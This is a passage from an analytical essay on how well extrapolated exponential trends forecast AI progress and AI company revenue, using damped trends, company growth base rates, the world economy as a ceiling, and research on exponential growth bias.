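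Farmer and Lafond's study probably makes trend extension look a little better than it is. They excluded 13 of their original 66 technologies because the full record showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster working with only part of that record would not have known to exclude them. But expert forecasts have a poor record too. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three.

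Their most relevant finding for AI is that faster-improving technologies were harder to predict. On average, K was 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement rate. METR's original seven-month doubling is a rate of 1.19 per year, which implies a K of about 0.92. With six years of history, the formula gives a typical error of about fourfold in either direction after 13 months. The time horizon of at least 16 hours was at least 4.4 times the forecast of 3.6 hours, so a miss of that size would have been ordinary. This is only a rough check, because METR's measure is not a measure of cost and grew faster than any of the 53 technologies improved.

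The next table applies the same idea to four forecasts that extended a trend. For each forecast, it shows the years of data behind the trend and the years from the starting value to the outcome.

| Forecast | Years of data | Years ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic | 2 | 3 | 140–400 times too high |
| Training compute, 2018 | 5 | 5.4 | Several thousand times too high |
| METR's time horizon | 6 | 1.1 | At least 4.4 times too low |
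| Training compute, 2024 | 14 | 1.6 | Within about 30% |

The two largest errors came from forecasts that extended at least as far into the future as their data went into the past. The four cases were chosen for their fame, so they cannot prove a rule, but they are consistent with the formula.

### Damped trends

Instead of assuming that the latest growth rate will last, a forecaster can assume that it will shrink by the same proportion every period. The forecasting researchers Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie introduced this method, the damped trend, in 1985, and others now use it as a standard benchmark. For a series that grows proportionally, with latest growth rate g, the forecast h years ahead is

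ln y(h) = ln y(0) + g × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. If φ is 1, this is an ordinary exponential. If φ is 0.9, each year's growth rate is 10% lower than the last.

American mobile phone subscriptions, which Coffman and Odlyzko list for 1985 to 2000, are one example. The number rose from 2.69 million in 1989 to 4.37 million in 1990, a continuous growth rate of 0.485 per year. The table extends this rate by ten years.

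| φ | Forecast for 2000 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 559 million |
| 0.95 | 177 million |
| 0.9 | 75 million |
| 0.8 | 25 million |

The actual figure was 97 million. Damping the trend by 10% a year gives a forecast close to that, while the undamped forecast is about twice the population of the United States. The result depends heavily on the damping factor φ, though, and the best value is clear only afterwards. A forecaster can estimate φ from similar series that have already run their course, but few of those exist for AI.

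Damping would have made the forecast of Anthropic's run rate worse. A damped trend with a φ of 0.8 gives $52 billion for the end of 2026, starting from $9 billion at the end of 2025 after ninefold growth over the previous year. A damped trend always predicts slowing growth, so it cannot predict an acceleration. Damping is useful because it limits the largest errors, which come from extending very fast growth over many years.

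### Base rates for company growth

Data from the investment firm ICONIQ suggest that a fast-growing software company's yearly growth rate falls by a third to a half each time its revenue doubles. For example, a company growing 90% a year would slow to between 45% and 60% by the time its revenue had doubled.

Anthropic's run rate grew 800% in the year to the end of 2025. The rule, which is based on other companies' records, gives growth of 89% to 221% for the following year, or a run rate of $17 billion to $29 billion at the end of 2026. Anthropic's base case of $20 billion and target of $26 billion both fall in this range, but the actual figure was about three times as high. For OpenAI, the rule gives a run rate of $22 billion to $27 billion for August 2026, and the actual figure was over $40 billion.

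The rule failed partly because it is based on data from much smaller companies. ICONIQ's data start at $50 million in revenue, while the two AI companies had billions. Axios searched for any company that had grown as fast as Anthropic at its size without relying on acquisitions or government contracts, and found none. Google's revenue rose from about $400 million to $6 billion between 2002 and 2005, an average of 2.5-fold a year. Zoom roughly quadrupled its revenue during the COVID-19 pandemic. The American mobile phone industry as a whole also grew more slowly, taking seven years, from 1993 to 2000, to increase its annual revenue from about $10 billion to $49 billion.

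These comparisons strongly suggest that growth will slow, because every earlier company slowed down, but they are poor evidence about when. OpenAI and Anthropic have already broken the pattern, but they sell similar products in the same market, so they count as little more than one exception.

Anthropic is planning for slower growth. PYMNTS reports that the company is targeting revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. If 2026 revenue comes to about $50 billion, reaching that target would mean doubling revenue every year, compared with growth of roughly tenfold a year up to now. The company has little room to grow more slowly than that, because its spending commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Financial Express. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds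 of billions of dollars to recoup its investment, and could struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation.

### The size of the world economy as a limit

Even a forecaster who rejects every base rate has to accept some limit. You and Bye point out that if frontier AI revenue keeps tripling, it will take about six years to reach the size of today's world economy. They call the calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. With combined revenue R of $105 billion a year in August 2026 and a world economy W of about $111 trillion, the time is

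t = ln(W/R) / g = ln(1,057) / ln 3 = 6.3 years

The date depends on the growth rate.

| Growth per year | Years until revenue equals today's world economy |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 |
| 4.7-fold, as in 2025 | 4.5 |
| 7.5-fold, as in 2026 to August | 3.5 |

Either growth slows before then, or AI changes the economy so much that today's figure no longer applies. The calculation provides no evidence for the second outcome, although some people take it seriously as a sign of what AI might do. Any steady exponential eventually reaches the size of the world economy. A restaurant chain that kept growing 15% a year would reach it too, but that isn't evidence that the chain would transform the economy.

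The exact ceiling has little effect on when the trend reaches it. Total sales in an economy can exceed its GDP, because GDP counts only the value that each business adds. But if revenue triples every year, doubling the ceiling delays the date by less than eight months, and allowing for 3% yearly growth in the world economy delays it by about two months.

The argument therefore gives a reliable upper limit on how long the trend can last, but not a date when it will end. Threefold growth cannot continue into the mid-2030s without an enormous change in the economy. But growth could slow next month, or continue at tenfold for two years and then fall below 72% a year, and still stay under the ceiling.

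Past trends have often slowed long before they reached their limits. In 2018 OpenAI noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, while the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars. That gap left room for about five more years of tenfold annual growth, but Epoch AI dates the slowdown to around 2018.

Coffman and Odlyzko describe an older case, the number of modems in the United States, which grew about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970 and passed 150,000. At that rate there would have been one for every American by about 1985 and 200 billion by 2000. Instead, growth fell to between 25% and 30% a year in the 1970s, as forecasters had predicted around 1970, and appears to have stayed near that level for most of the next two decades. Someone who expected growth to slow only once there was a modem for every American would have predicted the slowdown up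 to 15 years too late.

### Why people underestimate exponential growth

Absurd extrapolations can make people distrust every steep curve, but people tend to underestimate exponential growth when they judge it by intuition. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series without calculating. In one example, a pollution index read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and participants had to estimate its value five years later.

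Wagenaar and Sagaria asked participants to extend an index that multiplies by about 2.7 every year. The correct answer was about 22,000, whereas adding the latest increase of 93 each year gives 613. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to answer below a tenth of the correct value. The underestimate was larger when the growth rate was higher. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the answers.

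Psychologists now call this tendency exponential growth bias, and it helps explain why fast growth keeps surprising people who have seen the numbers. Using a log chart or a calculator removes the bias. The bias probably does not explain Anthropic's low forecast for 2026, because companies calculate such figures and Anthropic had a financial reason for caution.

The series in the experiment really was exponential, so the participants had an advantage that forecasters lack. Someone who corrects for the bias by trusting every steep curve would have believed the 1998 claim about internet traffic.
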